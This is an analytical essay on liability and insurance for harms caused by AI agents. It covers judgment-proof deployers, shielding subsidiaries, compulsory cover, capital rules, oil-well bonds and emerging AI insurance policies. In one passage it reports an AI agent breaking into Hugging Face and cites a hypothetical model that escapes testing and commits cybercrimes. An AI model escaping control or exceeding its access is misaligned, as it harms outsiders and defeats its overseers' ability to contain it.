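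A rich broker could achieve much the same thing by setting up a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns. If the broker gave the subsidiary $10,000 and had it run the agent, an accident would normally cost the broker no more than that $10,000. Running all five batches without checks would then be worthwhile for the subsidiary. Courts sometimes make the owner pay anyway, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but usually only if the owner has abused the separation between the companies, for example to commit fraud.

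New companies could also enter. Two of the broker's employees might leave, subscribe to the same agent and start taking orders, perhaps from their old employer. If the law makes a line of work expensive only for firms with substantial assets, the work will tend to shift to firms without them, even if nobody intends to escape liability.

Customers might prevent some of this. A shipper may insist on a broker that can pay for damaged freight, and a well-known company may not want its name connected with a careless contractor. But a customer has less reason to ask whether a broker can compensate outsiders, because the customer does not pay for their losses.

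### What happened in hazardous industries

In 1973 Allied Chemical stopped making a pesticide called Kepone and subcontracted the work to Life Sciences Products, a small company run by two of its former employees. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, report that Kepone dust covered the new company's floor and that its emissions occasionally stopped traffic nearby. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was by then worth $32 and never paid. The case shows how little a penalty can matter to a judgment-proof company, but not how often large companies subcontract hazardous work to such companies.

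In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for the same behaviour across the American economy, using a regression analysis of how many small firms entered it between 1967 and 1980. They focused on hazards that do a lot of damage but take a long time to appear, such as workers' exposure to carcinogens. A company has a strong reason to avoid paying for such harm, and many years to find a way. They linked the changes in liability rules of the early 1970s to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors, and suggested that large firms spinning off hazardous work may be a significant problem.

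We would expect the number of small firms to rise if large ones were shedding risky work, but the rise does not show that any particular company did so. Federal workplace safety regulation also expanded in the early 1970s, and small firms may have entered partly because they attracted less attention from inspectors. The comparison with AI agents is also imperfect. Salmon spoils within hours, so the broker's owner would have much less time to take money out of the company than the owner of a factory whose workers fall ill twenty years later.

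Alberini and Austin's own study compares strict liability with negligence more directly. Federal law made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up the worst contaminated sites, but states had their own laws for other sites. Twenty-seven states had adopted strict liability by 1987 and forty by 1995, while the others relied on negligence. Alberini and Austin compared the number of people injured in chemical spills in each state from 1987 to 1995.

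Alberini and Austin found that states with many spills and injuries were more likely to adopt strict liability. When they took this into account, strict liability was associated with roughly half as many injuries. Without that adjustment, they found more than twice as many injuries in states with the rule as in otherwise similar states, and still about 40 percent more after allowing for lasting differences between states. In a separate analysis of the states that had the rule, injuries fell by about 10 percent for every five years it had been in force.

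The improvement did not extend to small plants. In states with strict liability, a 1 percent increase in the number of manufacturing plants with 20 or fewer employees was associated with 1.24 percent more injuries, while the number of larger plants had no clear effect. In states with a negligence rule, a 1 percent increase in the number of larger plants was associated with 1.73 percent more injuries. Large companies may have become more careful under strict liability, or they may have handed dangerous work to small ones. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations because they do not include what any company spent on care or which work it contracted out.

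The main result also depends on how well Alberini and Austin modelled the states' choice of rule, and they could not fully correct their estimates of statistical uncertainty for that step. They counted plants rather than firms, and a small plant can belong to a rich company. In the published version, Alberini and Austin (2002) still find that strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe, and that smaller firms were associated with more releases where it applied. If both findings are right, smaller firms weakened the benefit of strict liability but did not cancel it.

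### What parent companies did when the law protected them

The Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* provides a cleaner test of what happens when a company no longer has to pay for its subsidiary. The case concerned when a parent company must pay to clean up pollution from an insolvent subsidiary's site. Some regional appeals courts had made parents pay if they controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to control it. The Supreme Court ruled that, unless a court could pierce the corporate veil, a parent had to pay only if it had itself operated the polluting facility. Appointing the subsidiary's directors and approving its budget did not count as operating the facility.

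The decision changed the law only in regions whose courts had been stricter. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, could therefore compare plants there with plants in regions where parent companies already had strong protection. Their data from 1994 to 2003 covered 6,953 parent companies, averaging 2.8 plants each. They also made the comparison among plants owned by the same parent and among plants that used the same chemicals.

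Over the five years after the decision, the newly protected companies' plants increased their toxic ground pollution by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. They made 15 to 17 percent fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment. Output and employment did not change measurably. The increase was concentrated in less solvent subsidiaries, as one would expect, because a parent's protection matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay.

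Less liability meant less care and about the same amount of activity. Akey and Appel note that the costs of cleaning up and preventing ground pollution are often fixed, so they don't change the cost of producing one more unit. But the broker pays for checks with every batch, so if a subsidiary protected it from liability for its agent's accidents, it would probably use the agent more as well as check it less.

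The study is more convincing than the spill data because it does not depend on comparing states that chose different laws. However, companies report their own emissions, although the EPA can penalise false reports, and nearly 85 percent of the plant records show no ground pollution. The EPA may also have become less willing to pursue subsidiaries close to insolvency, in which case weaker enforcement caused some of the change.

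An increase of 5 to 9 percent is also much smaller than the fivefold increase in danger when the broker stops checking. One reason is that polluters still had to obey rules about handling and disposing of toxic waste, and solvent subsidiaries still had to pay for their own clean-ups. Deployers of AI agents face fewer such rules in many industries, so shielding their parent companies could have a larger effect. But another reason is that the invented broker responds only to money, and the pollution figures suggest that real companies do not abandon precautions so readily.

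There is some evidence that companies already place dangerous work in subsidiaries far below the parent. Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes an analysis by Lee and Bansal of 7,400 businesses owned by the 67 largest American chemical groups. Six percent of the locations did pollution-intensive work, and the great majority of the most polluting ones were many layers below the parent. This is consistent with companies using subsidiaries to shield the parent from liability, but it might also reflect how the groups grew, for instance by buying polluting plants that already belonged to other companies' subsidiaries.

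Any strict liability law for AI deployers would have to address the question in *Bestfoods* of when a parent company is liable for what its subsidiary does. If the deployer is only the company that operates the agent, a parent could choose the subsidiary's directors, set its budget, collect its profits and still lose no more than its investment. If the law also covers anyone with the power to control the operator, the parent has a reason to insist on checks. Shavell thinks extending liability to other parties reduces risk to the extent that they have assets of their own and can control what the injurer does. A parent usually has both the assets and the control. The rich broker that hires a contractor has the assets but may have less control.

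### Cheap agents and downloadable models

A chemical company needs land, tanks and equipment, which a court can sell to pay victims. A deployer may need little more than a laptop and a subscription, yet its agent can still misdirect a $100,000 load of salmon. Cheap agents make it easier for people with almost no assets to cause large losses. The owner of a bankrupt factory also loses the factory, while the owner of a bankrupt brokerage could form a new company and subscribe to the same agent the following week. The brokerage owner has less reason to be careful, because bankruptcy would not end their future profits.

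Splitting a business into separate companies is also cheaper when it runs on AI agents. A broker that uses five agents could put each in its own company with $5,000, and an accident caused by one agent would leave the other four companies' money untouched. Splitting up five chemical plants this way would be much harder.

A deployer that subscribes to an agent has a supplier that can keep records and might cut off a reckless customer or pay the victim, but someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer may have no such supplier. Ramakrishnan notes that victims of a cyberattack will often find it harder to show which model the attacker used if it was downloadable than if it ran on the developer's servers, which can log what users do. If the person running the model is also poor, the victim may have nobody worth suing, even under strict liability. Making the developer pay instead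 might help, but only if the victim can identify the model.

Cheaper AI can also make deployers more careful. If a second AI system could check the broker's messages as well for $300 a batch instead of $3,000, checking would be worthwhile for anyone with at least $3,750 under strict liability, or $3,000 under negligence. A broker with $25,000 would then check every batch. It would still expect to pay only $500 in damages for a checked batch that causes $2,000 of expected harm, so it would run all five batches, and society would gain $20,500 instead of losing $10,000. Whether cheap AI makes judgment-proof deployers a bigger problem therefore depends partly on whether checking gets cheaper as quickly as deploying does.

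A deployer's incentive to prevent accidents also depends on their size. Most mistakes by a scheduling or purchasing agent may cost a few hundred dollars, which even a small firm can pay, so it has a full incentive to prevent them. It is judgment-proof only against larger losses. But one faulty update could spoil ten loads of salmon at once, and a broker with $150,000 can pay for only one of them.

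To measure the problem, one would need to compare each deployer's assets, after secured debts and including any insurance, with the losses its agents could plausibly cause. Counting small deployers would not be enough, because a software consultancy with five employees and $200,000 may be able to pay for any harm its agent is likely to cause, while a much larger company that lets agents control industrial equipment may not. For subsidiaries, one would also need to know whether a court could make the parent company pay.

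Even the richest AI companies, like Ramakrishnan's $5 billion developer, could be unable to pay for all the harm a catastrophe causes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that a company may take too little care if it expects the government to rescue it after a disaster. Trout has an interest in the subject because he works for a company that insures AI risks, but a company that expects a rescue does have less to lose. Insurance and minimum asset requirements are the usual remedies for deployers with too few assets, though Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that they can also keep some deployers out of activities they should be allowed to carry out.

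## Would compulsory insurance or capital rules restore the incentive?

Compulsory insurance can give a poor deployer as much reason to be careful as a rich one, but only if the insurer can tell how careful the deployer is. If it can't, the requirement reduces the use of agents without making any task safer. Capital rules, which bar deployers without enough money of their own from using agents, keep out the most dangerous firms, but also some whose work does more good than harm.

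### Turning a loss into a premium

The freight broker with $25,000 has no reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Its expected loss from an unchecked batch is only about $2,500, while an insurer covering a whole $100,000 load would charge at least $10,000.

A risk-averse broker might pay extra for insurance, but Shavell shows that even a risk-averse firm buys none if its assets are below a critical level. A firm that cares only about average results never buys insurance if its assets are smaller than the harm.

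A legal requirement to insure changes this because a firm that could never pay for an accident may still be able to pay a premium. In Shavell's example, a person has $100,000 and a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, he expects to lose $1,000. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, he must pay a $5,000 premium whether or not he causes any harm.

Suppose any broker using an agent must have $100,000 of cover. If the insurer can see whether the broker does the $3,000 checks, it charges $2,000 a batch with them and $10,000 without. A checked batch then costs the broker $5,000 in total, half as much as an unchecked one, so the broker checks and runs three batches, as a strictly liable broker with plenty of money would.

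If the insurer can't see the checks, it can't offer a discount for them. A fully insured broker gains nothing by checking, and the insurer knows this, so the premium is $10,000 whether or not the broker checks. Only the first batch, valued at $12,000, is still worth running.

| Rule for the broker with $25,000 | Batches run | Expected harm per task | Total expected harm | Net result for society |
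|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 4, unchecked | $10 | $40,000 | −$10,000 |
| Compulsory cover, insurer sees the checks | 3, checked | $2 | $6,000 | $11,000 |
| Compulsory cover, insurer cannot see them | 1, unchecked | $10 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Must own $100,000 | None | None | None | $0 |

Insurance that doesn't account for care therefore makes this broker's agent much scarcer and no safer. Society still gains $12,000 a month compared with no requirement, because the three batches the broker gives up were worth $18,000 and caused $30,000 of expected harm.

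When the insurer can see the checks, compulsory cover also reverses a result that counted heavily against strict liability. Without insurance, a broker with $35,000 left society $20,000 a month better off under negligence than under strict liability. With cover, it would run three checked batches under strict liability, for a gain to society of $11,000, and four under negligence, for a gain of $10,000. Poor brokers would also lose their price advantage. A checked batch would cost them $5,000, the same as it costs a rich broker, so the rich broker would have no reason to hire them as contractors.

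### Requiring assets instead

A capital rule is simpler because nobody has to watch what the broker does. But a $100,000 minimum for using agents would shut out a broker with $45,000 in capital that already checks its messages and produces a gain of $10,000 a month. In the freight example, the best threshold is $37,500, where checking starts to save the broker as much as it costs.

In his 2005 model, Shavell proves that the best asset threshold is always lower than the harm. A firm that can pay for nearly all the damage it might do has nearly the right incentives, so society gains almost nothing by excluding it and loses its useful work. He also finds that a threshold is worth having only if people with no assets would, on average, do more harm than good. Brokers meet this condition, since a broker with no assets would run five unchecked batches worth $32,000 and cause $50,000 of expected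 harm.

The usual complaint about capital rules is that they compare a firm's assets with the greatest harm it could cause rather than its expected harm. In Shavell's example, a chemical plant might cause several million dollars of damage, but its expected harm is only about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude operators able and willing to pay the $100,000.

If insurers can observe how much care policyholders take, the best insurance requirement does better than the best capital rule. Shavell notes a drawback: some people cannot afford the premium even though their activity is worthwhile. This matters less for companies because they can borrow against expected profits, so he favours requiring them to carry full cover.

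If insurers can't observe how much care is taken, either compulsory insurance or a capital rule may be better. In one of Shavell's examples, an activity has a 10 percent chance of causing $100 of harm, however much care people take. A third of people gain $15 from it, and the rest gain $5. Only the first group should take part, because the expected harm is $10. A capital rule can keep the second group out by requiring $50 in assets, so that everyone who takes part expects to lose at least $5, but it also excludes anyone in the first group who has less than $50. Compulsory insurance costs $10, which deters the second group and excludes only those in the first who can't afford the premium. Insurance is better here because care makes no difference. When care matters a lot, the capital rule can be better, because firms that meet it still have their own money at stake.

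Paying for insurance can itself make a firm less careful. The laws Shavell examined mostly let a firm count its own assets towards the requirement and insure the rest. An uninsured broker with $38,000 checks its messages because the checks cost $3,000 and save it $3,040. If it pays even $1,000 for insurance, it has only $37,000 left to lose and the checks save it $2,960, so it stops checking.

The size of the requirement also matters. When the insurer can see how much care a firm takes, a firm required to carry a given amount of cover behaves as if it owned that amount. Requiring $40,000 of cover would be enough to make the broker with $25,000 check, though the broker would run four batches instead of three. Requiring $30,000 would change nothing, because a broker with $30,000 doesn't check either.

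All this assumes that care makes accidents less likely, but a spending cap or a limit on how many pallets an agent can release at once mainly makes them smaller. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, reworked Shavell's model for precautions of this sort and found that it could be best to ban judgment-proof people from the activity. That makes sense for the poor broker, which gains nothing by cutting the possible harm from $100,000 to $50,000 because it would lose $25,000 either way.

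### What can an insurer do about careless customers?

The worry that insurance makes people careless is old, and the Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently for this reason. Shavell's *On Liability and Insurance* (1982) analysed how insurance changes the incentives that liability creates. His later article, *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, explains why the worry is mostly misplaced when injurers can pay for the harm they do.

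Its main example is a $1,000 precaution that cuts the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10 percent to 7 percent. An insurer that can see the precaution cuts the premium by $3,000 if the customer takes it, so he does. An insurer that can't see it may sell only $60,000 of cover. The customer then bears $40,000 of any loss, so the precaution saves him $1,200 on average and he still takes it. The insurer expects this and charges $4,200. Full cover would cost $10,000, because a fully covered customer would take no precaution, so he may well prefer the cheaper policy. Under strict liability the victim gets full compensation whichever he chooses, so Shavell sees no reason to ban insurance for such people or to force them to buy more.

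Partial cover works like a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays. A rich broker with a deductible of at least $37,500 would keep checking its messages even if its insurer never monitored it. The broker with $25,000 cannot pay a deductible that large. Deductibles are the easiest way for an insurer that can't monitor its customers to keep them careful, but they don't work for the firms that compulsory insurance is meant to reach.

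Exclusions have a similar weakness. The insurer could charge $2,000 a batch and refuse to pay if it found after an accident that nobody had checked the messages. This would work well with a rich broker, because going uncovered would cost it $10,000 a batch on average. The poor broker could buy the policy, skip the checks and risk its remaining $23,000. Its expected cost would be $4,300 a batch, less than the $5,000 it would pay if it checked. It would formally comply with the law, run three unchecked batches and leave the exporter with an uninsured claim. Under Britain's compulsory motor insurance, the insurer must generally pay the victim even when the driver has broken the policy's terms, and can then try to recover the money from the driver. This gives the insurer a strong reason to find out about carelessness before an accident.

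For AI agents, checking whether the broker takes care may be fairly cheap. The insurer could ask for the broker's logs every month and see whether an employee had approved the sampled messages, though not how attentively. If these audits cost $500 a batch, a checked batch would cost the broker $5,500, and the broker would still run three batches. Higher audit costs would start to prevent useful work. At $1,500 a batch, the broker would drop the third batch, even though it is worth $1,000 more than its checks and expected harm.

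An insurer can also learn from claims. Over twelve batches, a broker that never checks has a 72 percent chance of at least one accident, compared with 22 percent for one that checks. Premiums that rise after an accident therefore reward care even if nobody observes it. But the owner of a small brokerage can close the company and open another with a clean record. And if the developer has since replaced the agent's model, the insurer may learn little from a year of claims.

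### Texas oil wells and American cars

The best evidence that compulsory cover can work comes from oil and gas drilling in Texas. An exhausted well must be plugged with cement to prevent leaks, but a small driller can avoid the expense by going bankrupt. A 2001 law required drillers to post a bond, which guarantees that money will be available if the driller doesn't pay. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that the price of a bond depended on the driller's finances and safety record, so insurers had some information about how careful each driller was.

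Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the law's staggered start to measure its effects. Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, from March 2002 onwards. The regulator had already assigned the renewal months, so firms could not delay by choosing a later one, and those with early and late renewals were otherwise much alike.

According to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, the requirement raised the share of firms leaving the industry by about five percentage points, from roughly 11 percent. Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28 percent left in 2002, up from 17 percent the year before, while the share for the largest fifth stayed at about 7 percent. The small firms that remained cut their output by around 5 percent.

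The environment also benefited. The number of unplugged wells abandoned by firms leaving the industry fell from about 16 a month to about three, and rule violations fell by about 23 percent. These figures mainly compare the years before and after the law, so they are less certain than the figures for departures. However, the American Economic Association reports that violations of water protection rules fell among small drillers and hardly changed among large ones, as one would expect if the bonds were responsible.

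Compulsory cover in Texas made drilling safer but reduced the number of small drillers. Boomhower finds that most of their lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, and that some high-cost production, which may not have been worth its social cost, stopped. Strict liability on its own can cause the opposite shift, towards firms with few assets. The average Texas well became safer partly because the worst operators had left, and not only because the others took more care.

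The law did not solve the problem for good. Texas still had nearly 8,900 wells whose owners were bankrupt or no longer existed, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Oil & Gas Watch reports that the state's bond amounts, set in the early 1990s, are far too low to cover the $20,000 to $40,000 it costs to plug a well. Ho, in *Managing Environmental Liability*, compared bonds with plugging costs in 13 states and found them too low for the average abandoned well in 11. A bond below the cost of plugging puts the driller in the same position as a broker that must insure for $30,000.

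Drillers may still be passing wells to firms that cannot pay. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a study by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states, including Texas. Among wells that had stopped producing, those that had changed hands were five percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. For wells that large firms had passed to small ones, the gap was about nine points. Some of these sales may have been innocent, since a small firm with low costs can keep a poor well going for longer.

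The evidence from compulsory car insurance is less encouraging. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, compared American states from 1970 to 1998, when many of them made insurance compulsory. They found that traffic deaths rose as more drivers became insured, and attributed the increase to moral hazard.

Differences in what the insurers could observe can reconcile the two results. A bond company could look up a driller's violations and finances. A car insurer in the 1980s knew a driver's age, address and past accidents, but not whether he was tired or how fast he drove. Insurance for AI agents could resemble either case. An agent's logs record much more than a car of that period did, but an insurer has to ask for them and know what to look for.

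### Can insurers act as regulators?

Some legal scholars hope that insurers will help regulate AI by setting standards, inspecting companies and charging the dangerous ones more. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers often play this role well. Trout cites them for cases in which insurers did little about moral hazard, failed to cooperate with one another, or set premiums too low to win customers. Some insurers helped policyholders avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information.

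The complaint about hiding information is weaker under strict liability. When a company is liable only for negligence, its insurer can save money by making it look careful. Under strict liability the company must pay even if it was careful, so looking careful helps much less and the insurer has to prevent accidents to save money. Trout concludes that strict liability generally suits regulation by insurance better than negligence does.

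Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm only if something is already making companies too careless, such as an inability to pay, overconfidence or a race for market share. The insurer must then correct more carelessness than it creates by taking over the loss. Trout expects insurance to have the most room to help with rare disasters that hurt outsiders. Customers can punish a company whose product often injures them, but outsiders can't, and people tend to underestimate rare disasters. In December 2025, seven months before OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, he gave as one example a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes.

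Insurers can also pay for research that no single customer would fund. American car insurers jointly support an institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash. Trout thinks insurers could do something similar in AI, where a company that discovers how to make models safer bears the whole cost while its competitors share the benefit. An insurer that covered all of these companies would gain from fewer accidents at any of them.

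He does not expect this to happen by itself. He proposes a law requiring the few leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer they own together. A single insurer would avoid a price war over a risk nobody knows how to price. He would not let a company meet the requirement through an insurer it owns alone, since it would be paying premiums to itself. He prefers this narrow requirement to a broad one with low limits.

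That proposal concerns developers. An ordinary deployer, such as a freight broker, isn't racing anyone to build a new technology, and its accidents are neither rare nor enormous. But it can't pay for them, which ordinary compulsory insurance could fix. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) suggests that such a requirement could protect victims of deployers as well as developers, much as car insurance protects the victims of drivers. Three of the co-authors worked for a Japanese insurance group, which would have more insurance to sell under such a requirement.

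### When every agent fails at once

Insurance works best when accidents are independent. Suppose one insurer covers 1,000 brokers that each run three checked batches a month. Each month it collects $6 million in premiums and expects 60 accidents costing $6 million in total. If the accidents are independent, a month with 90 of them would be extremely rare.

But many of those brokers may be using the same model. Weil and colleagues expect a few developers to supply most agents, so one faulty model could cause failures in many businesses. If an update raised the risk to 50 percent for a month before anyone noticed, the insurer would face 1,500 accidents and $150 million in claims, equal to 25 months of premiums. To survive, it would need large reserves or insurance of its own, which brokers would pay for through higher premiums. If the insurer went bankrupt, the exporters would be no better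 off than if the brokers had been uninsured.

Catastrophes raise the same problem on a larger scale. Ramakrishnan's hypothetical developer has $5 billion and could cause $200 billion of harm. An insurer that could observe the developer's safety measures and pay the whole loss would charge at least $4 billion if the developer took none, but only $200 million if it adopted the comprehensive regime. The developer would then be willing to spend $200 million on that regime, and it could afford the premium too. But it would have trouble finding an insurer that can pay $200 billion.

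The United States has partly addressed this problem for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The owner of a large reactor must buy $500 million of insurance for each site from a pool of private insurers. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. The insurance and contributions together provide up to roughly $16 billion. The owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether to compensate the remaining victims.

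Sharing the second layer gives each owner a reason to care about how the others run their reactors. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the owners set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, though they also feared stricter regulation and losing the public's trust. The cap weakens this incentive because it makes the industry in effect judgment-proof for any harm above $16 billion, even if some owners could pay more. A fund of that size would cover 8 percent of the loss in Ramakrishnan's example.

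A shared fund could work for a handful of large AI developers that a government can easily identify, but it would be much harder to run for deployers. The United States has fewer than a hundred reactors, and each has a licence. Texas also enforced its bonds through licences. Nobody needs a licence to deploy an AI agent, so a government that wanted every deployer to carry insurance might have to make developers ask for proof of cover before opening an account. That requirement would apply to the broker with $25,000, but not to somebody running a downloaded model at home, who wouldn't need an account.

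## Will insurers cover AI agents, and on what terms?

Some insurers will cover harm done by AI agents, with advertised limits of up to $50 million. But since January 2026 American insurers have had a standard way to exclude generative AI from ordinary business policies. A freight broker that had to insure against a $100,000 loss could probably find cover, though few published terms would give it a reason to check its agent's messages.

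### Silent cover and the new exclusions

The broker probably already has a standard commercial general liability policy, which pays when a business injures people or damages their property. If the policy doesn't mention AI, it may well pay for the salmon. Insurers call this "silent" cover because they neither agreed to insure AI nor excluded it, and never charged for it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares it to the "silent cyber" problem of twenty years ago, when insurers found that ordinary policies were covering hacks. They responded by excluding hacks from those policies and selling cyber insurance separately.

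The same split has begun with AI. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, drafts the wording that most American general liability insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions (reprinted in PropertyCasualty360, 2025). The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as libel) "arising out of" generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third applies to separate policies for harm done by products and finished work. ISO defines generative AI as a learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including text and code. An agent that writes to a cold store fits that definition.

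Under the exclusion, the broker's insurer could refuse to pay no matter how careful the broker had been, even if it had tested the agent for a month. The insurance brokerage Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that the wording may apply even if AI was only one contributing factor, so the loss might still be excluded if the employee who approved the message also made a mistake.

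It is still unclear how many insurers use these exclusions. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin reports a growing number of requests to state regulators for permission to use them. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the exclusions, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. McMullin expects some insurers to hold back because a policy with a broad AI exclusion is harder to sell. No court has yet interpreted the wording in a leading case. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) was reporting that AI exclusions were spreading through both general liability and professional liability policies.

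A cyber policy might not fill the gap. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that most cyber policies are written to cover security events, such as unauthorised access. The broker's agent had permission to write to the cold store but named the wrong pallets. If an agent is working as designed, some insurers may treat its costly decision as a non-cyber event. Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their wording rather than added exclusions, but that helps victims of hacking more than it helps the salmon exporter.

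Many deployers may not know about the gap in their coverage. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers, believes insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). More than 20 states have adopted a model bulletin on AI from the national association of insurance regulators, but it governs insurers' own use of AI, not what they must tell customers about exclusions.

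### Policies written for AI

The closest match for the broker is a policy for small and medium-sized businesses that HSB, a subsidiary of the German reinsurer Munich Re, announced in March 2026. It covers lawsuits over injury or property damage caused by the customer's use of AI. HSB gives the example of an AI-controlled ventilation system that leaves water on a floor, where somebody slips. The policy pays for legal defence, settlements and judgments, according to IA Magazine's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*. HSB sells it through other insurers, and at launch it still needed regulators' approval.

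Munich Re has insured AI since 2018. Its coverage pays out when a model's performance has unexpected errors, according to the product page *aiSure*. Deployers can insure their own lost revenue and legal damages, and vendors can insure the guarantees they give customers. The insurer Mosaic sells a version to developers and vendors (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*).

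Two younger firms arrange policies, while other insurers carry the risk. Armilla AI works with Chaucer and other insurers at Lloyd's of London. Its cover is triggered when an AI system fails to perform as intended, according to *Armilla Launches Affirmative AI Liability Insurance with Lloyd's Underwriter, Chaucer*. In January, Armilla raised its limit to $25 million per organisation and said it had improved the cover for autonomous agents (Armilla AI, 2026). The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), whose launch Fortune (2025) reported, combines insurance with an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1.

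| Policy | What triggers payment | Advertised limit | Known conditions for the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSB | A lawsuit over injury or damage from the buyer's use of AI | Unpublished | Must buy through a partner insurer; duties of care unpublished |
| Munich Re aiSure | Unexpected errors in a model's performance | Unpublished; 15 million euros or dollars through Mosaic | Regular reports; price depends on volume |
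| Armilla AI | AI fails to perform as intended | $25 million | Must be a US company, under the terms of the 2025 launch |
| AIUC | Agent failures such as false output and data leaks | $50 million | Audit against AIUC-1 |

The AIUC entries and aiSure's pricing terms come from *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared 26 AI policies, older policies and exclusions with 55 kinds of AI threat. The contracts are generally not public, so it is hard to know what the specialist policies exclude. Of the 461 cases in which a product took a visible position on a threat, 53 percent claimed to cover it, 28 percent were silent and 20 percent excluded it. The team counted insurers' marketing as evidence of cover, and says the true share would be considerably smaller.

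The triggers could matter a great deal under strict liability. Suppose tests show that the broker's agent will cause one accident in 50 batches, and it does. The broker owes the exporter $100,000, but an insurer that covers only unexpected errors might refuse to pay because the agent performed as predicted. HSB's trigger fits strict liability better because it depends on the damage. None of these policies was designed for the largest disasters. AIUC's $50 million would cover 0.025% of the $200 billion catastrophe in Ramakrishnan's example.

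Holding several policies creates disputes, since each insurer can argue that another should pay. Chaucer and Armilla sell a package that combines $10 million of cyber cover with at least $25 million of AI cover. According to Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*, rules written in advance decide which policy applies when a loss involves both cyber and AI risks.

### What an insurer needs to price an agent

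An insurer needs to know how often an agent causes harm and how much each accident costs. It also needs a measure of exposure, which is how much opportunity for harm a customer creates. General liability insurers often use sales or payroll. A broker that replaced its dispatchers with an agent would cut its payroll while taking on a new risk, so a better measure would be the number of tasks completed or the value of the goods the agent can release.

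An insurer would need about 3,000 checked batches to estimate the broker's 2 percent accident rate to within half a percentage point with 95 percent confidence. The broker runs 36 batches a year. By combining the records of 84 similar brokers, the insurer could collect that many in a year, but the estimate would depend on the developer not replacing the model during that time.

Nobody has published such records. Leung and colleagues found that none of the dedicated AI policies had public data on how claims developed. Armilla and AIUC had been selling theirs for less than two years, and Munich Re does not release figures for aiSure. Lawsuits are a poor substitute. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that many are settled privately and others end years after the accident, so it recommends adding near misses and public reports. Most of the lawsuits that do become public concern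 other kinds of harm, not accidents like misdirected freight. A Gallagher study described by Insurance Journal found that AI-related lawsuits rose 137 percent from 2024 to 2025, with patents, copyright and privacy prominent among them.

What insurers cover may also have little to do with what goes wrong. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study of 3,054 public AI incidents. It found no incidents of model drift, in which a model gets worse as the world changes, though seven insurance products claimed to cover it. Three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Public incident lists miss a lot, and failures like drift rarely make the news, so finding no incidents doesn't mean that none occurred.

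### One faulty model, many claims

Even perfect data on individual accidents would leave the problem of shared models. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, show why adding customers doesn't solve it. Let q be the chance that a fault hits every customer at once, μ₀ the average loss in normal times and μ₁ the average loss during the fault. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss does not fall to zero. It approaches

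q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

The insurer in the earlier example has 1,000 brokers, each running three checked batches a month. If accidents are independent, its expected loss is $2,000 a batch. The standard deviation of its average loss per batch is only about $260, and more customers would shrink that further. If there is also a 1 percent chance each month that an update raises the risk of an accident to 50 percent for every broker, the expected loss rises to $2,480 a batch, which is manageable. But the standard deviation rises to nearly $4,800, and no number of extra brokers would reduce it much.

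The insurer would collect about $7.4 million a month and need $150 million for the bad month. If investors wanted a 10 percent annual return for putting the difference at risk, that would add about $400 a batch. A checked batch would then cost the broker roughly $5,880, slightly less than the $6,000 its third batch is worth, so the broker would keep that batch. If the insurer also spent $500 a batch on audits and passed on the cost, the broker would drop the third batch.

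Leung and colleagues found no public product that covered this build-up of losses across many insured companies. They expected insurers to respond first with lower limits or exclusions for failures at a single AI provider. By August, some insurance executives had told Claims Journal that parts of the industry were discussing such exclusions. These would keep the insurer solvent by leaving the brokers, and then the exporters, with the loss. Deployers could instead reduce the risk itself by keeping a second model ready. Insurers might later share losses in a pool or sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. Nobody has yet agreed what event should trigger such a bond for AI.
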